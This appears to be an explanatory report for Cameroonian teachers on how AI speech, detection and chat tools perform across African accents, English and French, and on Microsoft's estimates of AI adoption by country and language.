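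### How speech software copes with African accents

Speaking can be easier than typing on a phone, as the rural Ivorian teachers who struggled to type long stories might agree. Many voice tools first turn speech into text, and any mistakes carry over into the answer. Researchers measure them with the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. Suppose a teacher says, "My pupils cannot add fractions when the bottom numbers differ," which is ten words, and the software writes, "My people can add the fractions when bottom numbers differ." It replaced two words ("pupils" and "cannot"), left out one "the" and added another. The word error rate is (2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 40%. All four mistakes count the same, although only writing "can" for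 "cannot" reverses the meaning. If the software adds many words, the rate can exceed 100%.

*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested speech systems on 63 hours of African-accented English from more than 2,000 speakers, and on recordings in French, Arabic and 18 other languages. The table compares the systems' error rates on these recordings with their error rates on standard audiobook recordings. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

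| System | English audiobooks | African-accented English, clean recordings | English in African parliaments | French audiobooks | African-accented French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large (OpenAI) | 2.0% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Canary (Nvidia) | 1.5% | 38.0% | 27.4% | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.0% | 28.1% | 21.6% | – | 6.6% |
| SeamlessM4T (Meta) | 2.9% | 49.8% | 54.7% | 6.8% | 15.9% |
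| GPT-4o audio (OpenAI) | 5.3% | 36.5% | 41.9% | 22.7% | 22.3% |

Whisper got about one word in 50 wrong in English audiobooks and more than one in four in clean recordings of African-accented English. In French, its error rate rose from 5.4% to 9.3% on African-accented speech. The recordings differ in more than accent, so these figures don't show that Whisper serves Francophone Africans better than Anglophone ones. Much of the English material contains medical vocabulary, and the parliamentary recordings are noisy, with people talking over one another. Some systems may also have been trained on the older public recordings, and Awobade and colleagues found much higher error rates on newer ones. To isolate the effect of accent, researchers could have people from Yaoundé, Dakar and Paris read the same sentences into the same kind of phone.

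Error rates in African languages varied widely between systems. Gemini's was 16% in Swahili, 27% in Yoruba and 31% in Hausa, while GPT-4o's was 74%, 101% and 119%, which makes its output close to useless. Sahara, an African-built system, made fewer errors than Gemini in most of the African languages tested.

Word error rates can overstate the problem for a chatbot, which needs to understand a question but not write down every word. Systems such as Gemini often paraphrased the speech, which raises the error rate even when the meaning is right. Gemini also translated speech in many African languages into English better than older systems did. But some systems answered a question in the recording instead of writing it down, or added words that nobody had said.

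The same kind of gap appears in ordinary conversation. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) added unscripted speech and newer models. Across 14 African languages, the average error rate was 32.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.8% for a version of Sahara. Sahara's error rate in French was 12.6% when people talked about education and 23.8% when they talked about agriculture, though the test had only 376 French sentences. Even the best system, Sahara, had an error rate of about 20% on sentences containing numbers. Mistakes with numbers could be especially troublesome in a maths lesson or when a teacher dictates marks.

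The usual rankings are a poor guide to how well a speech recognition system handles African accents. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), recordings of North American and British speakers dominate the main public leaderboard.

### Speech that mixes languages

The software has even more trouble with people who switch languages as they talk. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of such speech from podcasts and YouTube videos, in 16 African languages and varieties including French. They told each system the dominant language in advance, which users rarely do. A newer version of Sahara had an average error rate of 35.9%, compared with 55.1% for Gemini 3.6 and 56.5% for the commercial service ElevenLabs. No system had an error rate below 24% in any language.

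Intron, the company that makes Sahara, employs some of the AfriVox team and everyone who wrote the two later studies, so independent researchers should check the ranking of the systems. There is less need to check the conclusion that mixed speech is difficult, because Intron's own system also did badly on it.

Ebika tested Whisper's largest model on 114 recordings each of Cameroon Pidgin and Camfranglais. When the model had to identify the language itself, its error rate was 80.6% for Pidgin and 64.9% for Camfranglais. It identified 53 of the Pidgin recordings as Yoruba, 40 as Swahili and only 9 as English. Setting the language to English for Pidgin lowered the error rate to 66.6%, and setting it to French for Camfranglais lowered it to 45.5%. Users of dictation software may get better results if they choose the language themselves, but a 45.5% error rate still means about four errors in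 an average Camfranglais sentence of nine or ten words.

These rates exaggerate the mistakes somewhat. Neither Pidgin nor Camfranglais has a standard spelling, so the software can recognise a word correctly and still be marked wrong for its spelling. Counted by letters instead of words, the best error rates were 32.3% for Pidgin and 26.3% for Camfranglais. All the recordings are of one man from Buea speaking in a quiet room, so they cannot show how well the software would understand a class of children in Bertoua.

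### Software that claims to detect AI-written text

Some schools and universities use detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American pupils aged about 13 or 14. The detectors were nearly always right about the American essays, but on average they wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

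The likely reason is a measure called perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. It combines the probabilities that the model gave to each word before seeing it:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three words in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is (1/64)^(−1/3), or 4. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity is 10. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words. People writing in a second language often use common words and familiar phrases, which also lowers perplexity. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

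Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the vocabulary. When ChatGPT replaced words in the TOEFL essays to make them sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. In another test, ChatGPT wrote college application essays and then revised them in more literary language, and the highest detection rate among the detectors fell from 100% to 13%. A pupil who wrote every word herself could therefore look more suspicious than one who had asked a chatbot to polish her essay.

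The 61.2% figure describes seven detectors from early 2023, and the software a school might buy now may perform differently. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, so the study includes no African writers, and it doesn't test French. The two groups of writers also differed in age and in the essays they had to write. Before relying on a current detector, a school in Cameroon would need to know how often it wrongly flags essays as AI-written when pupils write in English or French as a second language.

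Even a much better detector can produce many false accusations if few pupils use AI. Suppose AI wrote 5 of 50 essays and the detector catches 4 of those 5. The table shows how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged essay at three false-alarm rates.

| Honest essays wrongly flagged | Number of honest essays flagged, out of 45 | Chance that AI wrote a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | about 27 | 13% |
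| 5% | about 2 | 64% |
| 1% | about 0.5 | 90% |

If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays, more than a third of the essays it flagged would be honest work. Even at 1%, a teacher who checked ten essays from each of 45 honest pupils would wrongly flag four or five of the 450.

A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of cheating. A teacher can ask to see notes or an earlier draft, or ask the pupil to explain a paragraph aloud in whichever language the pupil speaks best. Teachers need the same protection when a training programme checks their own assignments. A teacher in Bertoua who writes an assignment in English, her weaker official language, may use the same plain vocabulary that the 2023 detectors flagged. If the programme allows chatbots for correcting grammar, it has to say so in advance, because a detector cannot distinguish permitted help from an essay that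 a chatbot wrote in full.

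## How answers differ when the same question is asked in English or French

The right answer to a question about school, tax or the law often depends on the country, but people rarely name their country when they ask. The language of the question is one of the few clues to where they live, and it is a poor clue in Africa. Much English text online comes from the United States and Britain, and much French text comes from France. A teacher in Cameroon who asks a chatbot the same question in both languages can therefore get an answer about American or British schools in English and one about French schools in French.

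### Which country an answer describes

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions that name no country, such as at what age children start learning to read in school. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for the main countries where each language is spoken. For French, these were France, Belgium, Switzerland, Canada, Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but not Cameroon. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions.

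Each country's ratio was the share of answers that fitted it, divided by the share it would have if the model treated all the countries alike. A ratio above 1 meant that the answers favoured the country. If equal treatment would give Mali 14% of the matches and a model gave it 7%, its ratio would be 0.5. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, Mali and DR Congo scored below 1. In English, the United States scored above 1, while South Africa, Australia and New Zealand scored below 1.

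Countries with more speakers generally had higher ratios, but population explained only 41% of the variation. DR Congo shows that population is not the whole explanation. The OIF estimates that 51% of its more than 100 million people speak French, so it is not far behind France in speakers. The amount of text each country publishes probably matters too.

American answers also turned up in other languages. Models gave the American answer in about 50% of responses, although it matched the correct local answer only about 26% of the time. When the researchers asked in French when the constitution was signed, one response gave the date of the American constitution, 17 September 1787. The American answer replaced the local one in this way in 6.5% of responses and appeared alongside a correct local answer in 17.5%. Models overused the American answer most on questions about the state and the country,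 such as the reading age and the length of compulsory schooling, where they gave it 41% of the time although it was locally correct only 10% of the time.

A chatbot's instructions affect how often its answers assume one country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, sent seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese. Without extra instructions, American models answered 29% of the English prompts with US rules, and most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single best answer, the seven models used US rules in 74.5% of their English answers and China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese answers. An instruction to be direct and concise did not have this effect. The study did not test French, but a company that tells a teaching chatbot to give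 one definite answer could also cause it to assume one country's rules.

Asking in a local language doesn't reliably produce answers with more local knowledge. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that models were slightly more culturally sensitive in the local language for France, Spain and Germany, but slightly more so in English for Turkey, India, Japan and South Korea. One possible reason is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs on pictures from 12 African countries, written by native speakers in English and 15 African languages. Openly available models did better in English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well in English and the African languages. Neither study covers French as Africans use it.

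### Measuring whether answers agree

Cross-lingual consistency means that a model gives the same answer to a question in any language. Researchers test it by asking the same question in each language and having people or another model compare the answers. Consistency is easily confused with accuracy, according to *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), because a model that is always right is also always consistent. The paper therefore separates pairs of answers by whether both, only one, or neither is correct.

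A model can be about equally accurate in English and French and still answer many questions differently. If it gets a share E of questions right in English, F in French and B in both, the share it gets right in only one language is E + F − 2B. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 63% of quiz questions correctly in English and 66% in French. From these scores alone, B could be between 29% and 63%, so the share it got right in only one language could be between 3% and 71%.

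Mosolova and Seddah gave 3,300 multiple-choice questions in six European languages to 30 open models. Average accuracy was 51% in both English and French and 45% to 47% in the other four, and 17 of the 30 models did better in French than in English. On average, a model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages but not in others, so the average share answered correctly in only one of English and French is at most 52%.

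Some of this inconsistency is due to chance. With four options per question, a model that guessed independently in each of the six languages would be right in some but not all of them 82% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about Africa, since about half of the 8,640 questions in its larger French collection relate to Europe and 4% to Africa.

Some strong models are much more consistent when the country is clear. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models voted on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a small Swiss language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. The largest differences involved Italian and Romansh. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the questions in German, 19% in French and 82% in Romansh. It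 also refused to answer many of the questions in Romansh. The test didn't include English, and yes-or-no answers leave less room for differences than written explanations.

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, compared longer answers by sending Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts three times each in six languages. French answers averaged 266 words and English ones 213, partly because French usually needs more words to say the same thing. The content also differed. To explain how a neural network learns, the French answers used the example of estimating a flat's price, the German ones throwing darts and the Romanian ones tasting wine. In reply to a prompt about emotional support, only the German answers gave a national helpline number, which serves Germany and would be of little use to German speakers elsewhere. By contrast, the Romanian answers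 about honouring a dead relative left out Romanian Orthodox customs and read like a translated general guide.

These are one researcher's judgements of one model. A larger comparison of English and French would also need to ask each question more than once in the same language, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the language doesn't change. If two English answers agreed 80% of the time, and an English and a French answer agreed 70% of the time, the change of language would account for about 10 of the 30 points of disagreement.

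### Social bias in English and Swahili

Answers can also carry different stereotypes in different languages. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete sentence openings about social groups in English and Swahili, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the endings contained stereotypes. But the overall rates were almost the same in both languages, at 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Swahili for GPT-5.2, and 37.9% and 38.0% for Gemini.

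The rates for particular groups differed more. In prompts about race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2's stereotype rate was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Its refusals, all of them in English, may explain much of this gap. Judging from the published statistics, there were about 600 such prompts in each language, and GPT-5.2 refused 104 of the English ones. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, excluding them would raise the English rate to about 47% and narrow the gap from 12 points to about four.

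Gemini's stereotypes also differed in tone. The judge rated 19.8% of them neutral in English and 40.1% in Swahili, and rated 28.1% positive in English and 13.6% in Swahili. When the opening was about what people would think of a successful woman, Gemini wrote in English that she was bossy or difficult, and in Swahili that she had perhaps been lucky or had help. A company that looked only for the English stereotype would miss the Swahili one.

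The judge may have missed some stereotypes in Swahili. On a separate set of social media posts, it correctly identified signs of stress in 90.3% of the English originals but only 82.3% of the Swahili translations. The comparison did not include French. Results in French could differ because French text could bring in stereotypes from France, for example about African migrants, that an English test would not cover.

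### Which documents a chatbot cites

Many chatbots search the web or a set of documents before they answer and cite what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of a document affects whether a model cites it. They first gave OpenAI's o3 English questions, each with several relevant English documents, and had it write short reports with citations. They kept 792 sentences whose citations they could verify.

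For each sentence, only the cited document was translated, and the others were left in English. Six open models then had to name the document that supported the sentence. The table shows how often they picked the right one, by the language of that document.

| Model | English | French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 30.4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 22.4% |
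| Qwen 3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 67.3% |

Translating the document lowered accuracy by an average of 8.8 points in French and 23.9 points in Swahili. The French drop for Llama 3.1 8B was not statistically significant. In another experiment, each model had to choose between a relevant and an irrelevant document. The models cited the irrelevant document more often when it was in English and the relevant one was in another language.

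The preference for English depends partly on the language of the question. Ki and colleagues also translated the questions, and the models then often did best when the right document was in the same language as the question and the others were in English. This was true of four of the six models in French. Asking in French may therefore make a chatbot more likely to cite French sources.

Some of the effect may come from matching words. The o3 model wrote the original sentences from English documents, so they probably share more wording with the English versions than with the translations. Ki and colleagues found that similarity of meaning between question and document could not fully explain the preference. They did not test commercial chatbots with their own search engines, which could also favour English pages before the model cites anything.

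The result matters in Cameroon if an official document exists in only one language. A teacher who asks in English about a rule published only in French could get an answer based on an English page about another country. She would see which country the page concerns if she opened the link under the answer.

### A lesson plan for ten-year-olds in Cameroon

This example is hypothetical because no study appears to have compared English and French lesson plans for Cameroon. A teacher asks a chatbot for a 45-minute lesson on adding fractions for ten-year-olds, first in English and then in French, without naming her country or school system. The table shows where the two plans might come from and what a Cameroonian class would need. It assumes that children start school at six and do not repeat a year.

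| | English answer might use | French answer might use | Anglophone class in Cameroon | Francophone class in Cameroon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Grade 5 (United States) or Year 6 (England) | CM2 (France) | Class 5 | CM1 |
| Syllabus | American or English standards | France's national programme | Cameroon's Anglophone syllabus | Cameroon's Francophone syllabus |
| Examination at the end of primary school | American state tests or England's national tests | None | First School Leaving Certificate | Certificat d'études primaires |
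| Money in examples | Dollars or pounds | Euros | CFA francs | CFA francs |
| One and a half | 1.5 | 1,5 | 1.5 | 1,5 |

The teacher should first check the class, because the same name can refer to different years of school. CM2 is the fifth year of primary school in France but the sixth in Cameroon, where an extra year, the SIL, comes before CP. A French plan for CM2 would therefore look familiar to a Francophone teacher in Cameroon, although it was written for pupils with one year less of primary school. England's Year 6 and Cameroon's Class 6 are just as easy to confuse.

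She should then compare the objectives with her own system's official syllabus. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which AI-written plans rarely referred to official standards, and some contained factual errors or invented resources. If a plan names a textbook or a ministry document, she needs to make sure it exists and her school uses it. She should also check that any exam practice matches the format of her pupils' exam.

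Numbers can cause mistakes even when the teaching is sound. In English, 1,500 francs means one thousand five hundred, but a pupil who has learned French notation could read it as one and a half. Replacing euros with CFA francs may not be enough, because people in Cameroon don't use centimes. A pencil that costs 1.25 euros needs a new price and perhaps a new calculation. American lesson plans may also use inches and pounds.

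A lesson plan can use local examples and still not fit the syllabus. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts compared AI-generated plans with those of Ghana's national curriculum body. They found the AI plans more engaging and closer to local life, but the official plans covered national priorities such as inclusion more systematically. A Cameroonian teacher could likewise get a plan with examples about plantains and market stalls but content from the wrong school year.

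Naming the country in a prompt can improve answers but still leave errors. Tonja and colleagues included the country in their prompts because the models did better with it. Mor-Lan and colleagues also named the country in one experiment, and American answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors in more accurate models. In Cameroon, a teacher also has to name the school system, especially if she writes in English but teaches in a Francophone school. Even then, she may have to explain a term such as "inclusive education". One teacher in the Bertoua pilot by Cannanure and colleagues used that term and got an answer that felt culturally foreign.

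Asking in both languages can expose some errors. If the English plan is for Grade 5 and has prices in dollars, and the French one has prices in euros, she can see that neither is about Cameroon. But the plans may agree and both be wrong, for example because they rely on the same American material.

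## Whether language affects how many people use AI, and in which language

In 2024, people in Africa wrote to a free Microsoft chatbot in English more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest, and almost never in an African language. Countries whose main language has little digital text have fewer AI users, but income, electricity, internet access and age account for most of that gap. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft, and little of it separates English from French.

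### The language people wrote in

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, between April and September 2024. They randomly sampled up to 250 users from each of 227 countries and territories, and up to 20 conversations per user. They excluded people with fewer than five conversations to study those who had found the tool useful enough to return.

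Software identified the language of each conversation. For each country, the researchers compared the share of users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. The share of users was generally lower than the share of the population in Europe and the Americas, but higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania, where English was therefore overrepresented. African languages hardly appeared in the conversations.

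In Cameroon, for example, about a quarter of people speak English. If, hypothetically, 40% of the Cameroonian users had written mainly in English, English would count as overrepresented. Estimates of how many people know English are rough, but Daepp and Slaughter used the higher of two published estimates for each country, which makes overrepresentation harder to find.

The comparison measures only whether users wrote mainly in English. A user in Douala who did not write mainly in English probably wrote in French, but the results do not show how many Francophone Africans kept to French and how many switched to English. Someone who had eleven conversations in English and nine in French would count as an English user.

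### Whether poor answers explain the choice

People may write in English because they get worse answers in their own language. To examine this, Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with scores on MMLU-ProX, a harder version of the MMLU test with up to ten possible answers per question. The table shows the average scores of 15 models.

| Region | Languages with a score | Average score |
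|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6 |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1 |
| Africa | 5 | 41.3 |

When a language scored below about 65, people generally used it less than one-hundredth as often as English, and a somewhat higher score made little difference. Above 65, use generally rose with the score. If this threshold is real, raising an African language's score from 41 to 55 would change use little, because people would still find the answers too poor to justify giving up English.

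The sample may exaggerate the threshold, however. A language that people speak mainly in one country can have only about 250 users in the sample. If half of all users wrote mainly in English, 250 users would be 0.9% of the English total, so such a language would fall below one-hundredth of English use however good its answers were. Spanish, French and Portuguese could pass that level more easily because people speak them in many countries. Arabic is a fairer test because more than 20 countries use it, and its use was also below one-hundredth of English use. Poor answers may therefore reduce use, but the exact threshold of 65 is much less certain.

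A model's low score in a language and low use of AI in that language can also have the same cause. If schools do not teach people to write a language, a model has little text to learn from, and few people will write to a chatbot in it. Most Cameroonians would have written to Copilot in French or English even if it had answered perfectly in Ewondo.

### Schooling, early users and habit

Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer ones. A Nigerian student will probably paste an assignment into a chatbot in English, because the teacher set it in English and expects an answer in the same language. If schooling is the main reason for the choice of language, students in Francophone countries should mostly write in French. Counting French conversations in Senegal or Gabon would help to test this.

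The early users also differed from the population as a whole. Suppose 24% of a country's people know English, but 60% of its chatbot users do, because they are younger, more educated or more likely to live in a city. If half of the users write in English, that is more than the share of the population who know English, but less than the share of users who do. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may have adopted AI earlier than others, which they give as a possible reason for the large share of schoolwork.

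Leaving out occasional users may hide part of the effect of poor-quality answers. Someone who tried Wolof once, got a useless answer and never came back would not be in the sample. Those who remained had found a way to make the tool work, and for many that may have meant using English.

Habit could produce the same pattern. A person who has searched the web in English for ten years may keep using English with a chatbot, especially if the phone's keyboard corrects English and marks every Yoruba word as a mistake. Data on the language the same people use for web searches would help test this. If they used English as often in searches as with chatbots, the quality of the chatbot's answers would be a less likely explanation.

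Daepp and Slaughter say they can describe patterns but not identify causes. They suggest studying what happens when a company releases a model that is much better in a particular language. Swahili would be a good case, because many Kenyans and Tanzanians learn to write it at school, and the best current models score almost as well in Swahili as in English. If poor answers were the main reason people avoided Swahili, its share of conversations should have risen since 2024. If it has not, schooling and habit probably matter more. The Copilot sample ends in September 2024, too early to show whether the share rose.

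### The gap between countries

Some people may react to poor answers by not using AI at all, and a sample of regular users would miss them. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) instead compares 147 countries and other economies by AI user share, Microsoft's estimate of the percentage of working-age people who have used a generative AI product in a given period. All of the researchers work for Microsoft.

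They first sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by how much text each has in the web collection FineWeb2. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from its language entry in the CIA's *World Factbook*. If that language was not on the high- or mid-resource list, they counted the country as low-resource.

In 2025, the average AI user share was 9.9% in the low-resource countries and 21.3% in the others. Much of this 11.4-percentage-point gap is unrelated to language, because the low-resource countries also tend to be poorer and have fewer people online. The researchers accounted for income per person, access to electricity, internet use and the age of the population.

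To do so, they estimated how likely each country was to be low-resource, judging only by these four characteristics. A comparison country with probability p then received the weight

weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A comparison country with a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 4, while one with a probability of 0.02, the lowest value the researchers allowed, has a weight of about 0.02. Poorer countries therefore count for much more than rich ones such as France. The researchers then estimated the gap in AI use that remained after this weighting. They also tried three other methods.

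| Method | Fewer AI users in low-resource countries, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted model for percentages (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a prediction model | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression without weighting | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

The four estimates are close together, but two of the intervals just include zero, so the evidence for a language effect is moderate. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because all four methods use the same countries and labels. The weighted comparison has an effective sample of about 21 comparison countries, because a few poorer countries receive most of the weight.

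On the main estimate, language would account for 2.1 of the 11.4 points, less than a fifth of the raw gap. Misra and colleagues describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 is 21% of 10, the percentage of people who use AI in low-resource countries. The interval for the 21% is 4% to 38%. Without the language disadvantage, 12.1% of people would use AI, so these countries have about 17% fewer users than they would otherwise. In a country with a million people of working age, this means about 100,000 AI users instead of 121,000.

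The estimated gap was smaller in 2024, at 1.2 points, but the researchers found no statistically significant change. They estimated the change at 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00, so the gap could have grown or shrunk by more than a point without the study detecting it. A single year is also a short time in which to look for a trend.

The study also leaves out literacy and schooling. Countries where most people speak a low-resource language may also have more adults who cannot read and would find it hard to use a text chatbot in any language. This could account for some of the 2.1 points. The researchers recognise that low literacy can keep people from using AI even where the official language is high-resource, but they still conclude that building better training data for low-resource languages is "the only solution". Their comparison does not support such a strong claim,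 because it doesn't show what happened in any country after its language gained data.

### Why Cameroon counts as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire does not

Giving a whole country one language label works well for Japan, where nearly everyone speaks and reads Japanese. It works much less well in Africa, where GPT-5 had to choose between an official language and the languages people speak at home. The table, which shows some of its choices, lists Cameroon under French, although English is also official there. Some of the countries listed under French have recently ended the language's official status.

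| Official language | Labelled high-resource | Labelled low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| French | Benin, Cameroon, Chad, DR Congo, Gabon, Guinea, Mali, Senegal, Togo | Burkina Faso, Burundi, Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Madagascar, Niger |
| English | The Gambia, Kenya, Liberia, Nigeria | Ghana, Malawi, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia |

These labels don't match how many people can use the official language. A much larger share of people can read French in Côte d'Ivoire than in Mali, yet Mali counts as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource. Liberia and Sierra Leone also have different labels, although they are neighbours where English is official and most people speak an English-based creole.

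Similar problems appear elsewhere. Misra and colleagues give Guarani as an example of a low-resource language, but they label Paraguay, where most people speak it, high-resource because of Spanish. They also list Indonesian as mid-resource but label Indonesia low-resource.

Mislabelling an African country probably affects the result more than mislabelling a country elsewhere, because of the weighting. Benin and DR Congo are much closer to the low-resource countries in income and internet access than France or Chile are, so they probably get much of the weight in the comparison group. Labelling them low-resource would have made the comparison group quite different.

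Random labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller, because each group ends up with some countries that belong in the other. Misra and colleagues say that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps, which is consistent with random errors, though they do not describe those alternatives. But the errors may not be random. If GPT-5 tended to choose the home language in countries where few people read the official language, the low-resource label would partly measure literacy.

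The label means that the study assumes no language disadvantage in Cameroon. This may be reasonable for a teacher who reads and writes French well, but not for people who can read neither official language, or for someone in Yaoundé who has only an English-language tool. The study also places English and French in the same group, so it cannot show whether French speakers are less likely to use AI than English speakers.

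### How Microsoft estimates the number of AI users

Microsoft calculates the AI user share from anonymous data it collects through its own products. It adjusts these data for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population, according to *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The measure counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts as much as someone who uses one every day. It doesn't record which language people use.

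Microsoft's products run mainly on computers, while most people online in Africa use phones. The teachers in Bertoua mostly used Meta AI. Microsoft probably cannot directly observe that use on Android phones, so it has to estimate it from other information.

A much simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose 40% of a country's working-age people are online, one in ten of those online uses a Windows computer, and Microsoft finds that 30% of these computer users use AI. The table shows the national share of AI users under three assumptions about the phone users.

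| AI use among people who only have a phone | National AI user share |
|---|---|
| Half as common as among computer users (15%) | 6.6% |
| Equally common (30%) | 12.0% |
| One and a half times as common (45%) | 17.4% |

The same computer data can therefore lead to a low estimate or one almost three times as high. Microsoft's actual method is more elaborate, but it also has to infer phone users' behaviour from indirect evidence. The 2.1-point language gap that Misra and colleagues found is small compared with this uncertainty. If people in low-resource countries rely on phones more than people in other countries with a similar income, the method could create or hide part of the gap.

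Estimates of AI use in Kenya differ by a factor of eleven. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of online adults had used an AI tool in the past month with Microsoft's estimate of 8.7%. The survey covered only people who were online, while Microsoft counts everyone of working age, but this cannot explain the whole gap. If 97.5% of online Kenyans used AI and the national share were 8.7%, only about 9% of Kenyans would be online (8.7 ÷ 97.5), and the real figure is far higher. Either people who answer online surveys use AI much more than other internet users, or Microsoft misses many Kenyan users, or both. Nearly all the teachers in the small Bertoua pilot had used AI, so it is quite possible for almost everyone in a connected group to use AI where the national estimate is low.

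### English-speaking and French-speaking countries

The table gives Microsoft's 2026 estimates for several countries where schools and governments work mainly in English or French. The figures for the richer countries cover the first quarter of the year.

| Country | Main language of government and school | AI user share |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | English | 48.4% |
| France | French | 47.8% |
| New Zealand | English | 43.0% |
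| United Kingdom | English | 42.2% |
| Canada | English and French | 37.3% |
| United States | English | 31.3% |
| South Africa | English | 23.1% |
| Nigeria | English | about 10% |
| Kenya | English | 8.7% |

French doesn't prevent high use in a rich country, since France is far ahead of the United States. English doesn't guarantee high use either, because Ireland's share is more than five times Kenya's. South Africa ranks 46th of 147 economies, based on the figure reported by the South African news site IT-Online. Misra and colleagues label South Africa low-resource and Kenya and Nigeria high-resource, but South Africa's share is more than twice that of either country. Its higher income is a likely reason.

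These figures don't show whether Francophone Africans use AI less than Anglophone Africans. Microsoft publishes its estimates for individual economies as a public dataset, but its reports group them into the Global North and the Global South, broadly the richer and the poorer countries, and not by official language. A simple average for each language group would also be misleading, because one rich country could determine which group appears to be ahead. The average for South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya is about 14%, but about 9% without South Africa.

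A better comparison would pair countries with similar income and internet access, such as Benin with Ghana or Senegal with Kenya, and check whether the result depends on any single pair. Even then, a difference of two or three points could come from the way Microsoft adjusts for phones. Cameroon would be the natural place to compare the two languages, but its only figure is a national one that combines the Francophone and Anglophone regions, and the conflict in the Anglophone regions would also distort a comparison. Only a survey that asked people about both their language and their use of AI could separate the groups.

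Language may also matter less than which tools people can get for free. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* links the spread of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Africa to how accessible it is. A free tool can gain users in both French- and English-speaking countries without being better than other tools in French or African languages.

### The widening gap between richer and poorer countries

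Paoli (2026), in *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen*, expected Microsoft's next update in August 2026, but the company released it on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The table combines Microsoft's earlier figures with the main figures from that update, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

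| AI user share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

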